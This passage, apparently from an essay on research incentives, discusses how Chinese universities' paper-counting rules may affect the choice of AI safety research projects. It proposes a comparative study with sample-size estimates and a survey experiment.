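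New funding may matter more from now on. In July 2026, after these papers appeared, Tsinghua's College of AI launched a safety hub modelled partly on Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two centres where safety researchers from different organisations work side by side. The hub plans to send students abroad and bring in visiting researchers. It could give some students time for a slow project, especially if it pays them and doesn't require Class A papers in return, but its terms are not public.

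The format of the newer work has changed less than its subjects. *DeceptionBench* went to NeurIPS like any other benchmark. *When Alignment Fails*, the November 2025 paper on attacking robots, had a follow-up by April 2026, *STRONG-VLA*, which proposes a way to make such robots more resistant. Pressure to produce papers would explain publishing an attack and then a repair five months later. But if the same team wrote both, the quick pace probably reflects publishing habits in machine learning more than Chinese rules that count papers, because the project behind the first paper was led from Westlake University, where outside specialists review tenure cases.

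On this evidence, researchers seem more likely to write conference papers on new topics than to gain the freedom to choose problems that take years. The strongest sign of that freedom would be a university group that worked on one question for several years, published little in the meantime and kept its students. There seems to be no public record of such a group in Chinese AI safety research.

### A study that could answer the question

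A useful study would compare safety papers by type and project length at universities that changed their rules and at similar ones that did not. It should use the date each computing faculty changed its rules, because the national dates are a poor guide to what a particular student had to do. Language-model safety has no baseline from before 2020, so in that field the comparison would work only for later rule changes.

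| Change | Direction | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First talent-evaluation pilots, from September 2022 | Looser, at least on paper | Similar universities outside the pilots |
| Zhejiang University of Technology's rules for students entering from 2024 | Depends on the rules for earlier students | Students of the same supervisors who entered in 2023 |
| USTC's higher requirement, from May 2026 | Stricter | Earlier USTC students, and faculties that left their rules alone |

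The change at USTC is a good test because it runs against the reform. If counting papers drives researchers' choice of problems, short projects should become more common there over the next few years. That would be stronger evidence than a decline in short projects at a pilot university, which could happen because the university was becoming richer and more secure for reasons unrelated to the reform.

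Researchers would gather every safety paper with one of these universities as its first affiliation, including work on small models, and have people sort the papers by type without seeing the authors' names. To measure project length, they could ask each first author when the project began and check the answer against grant records or the earliest dated code. The main result would be the change in the share of short projects where the rules changed, minus the change in that share where they did not. Comparing students with tenured professors at the same university would help show whether the degree rules were responsible.

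The study would need a lot of papers. Suppose that 60% of projects at both kinds of university take less than a year, and that a looser rule cuts this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 760 papers in each of four groups (before and after the rule change, at universities with and without it). That is roughly 3,000 papers, more than four years of output from all Chinese institutions at the April 2026 rate. Detecting a fall to 40% would take only about 750 papers in total. Both figures are too low, because papers from the same research group tend to be similar and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated papers.

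The most serious problem in measuring the reform's effect is that other major events happened at about the same time. The government announced the pilots in September 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October, and ChatGPT appeared in November. Any difference between papers written before and after the pilots could therefore reflect these other events. Comparing the pilot universities with others helps only if the events affected both groups equally. They may not have, because the first pilots included Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities, which could probably hire people and buy computing power faster than most.

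The written rules may also differ from those applied in practice. A faculty can drop its requirement while supervisors keep an informal one, or keep a requirement that it routinely waives. The team would have to ask recent graduates what their supervisors expected. A similar difficulty arises when a student at a pilot university writes a paper with someone elsewhere who still needs Class A credit.

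The study would also miss failed projects, which matter most. Chinese doctoral students usually have to present a thesis proposal before they begin the main research. If universities allowed it, researchers could compare these proposals with the finished theses to see which students planned a slow project and later gave it up. Getting access would be difficult, and the comparison would miss any students who expected trouble and proposed an easier project from the start.

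A survey experiment could get around that last problem and would be much quicker. Researchers would describe two projects to doctoral students, such as a six-month benchmark and a two-year study of how a model forms its goals, and ask each student to choose one. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the students that their degree required two Class A papers, and the other half that it depended only on outside reviews of the thesis. About 390 students in each half would be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share choosing the benchmark. The answers would be hypothetical, and students who have spent years under one system may find it hard to imagine another, but random assignment would rule out most other explanations.
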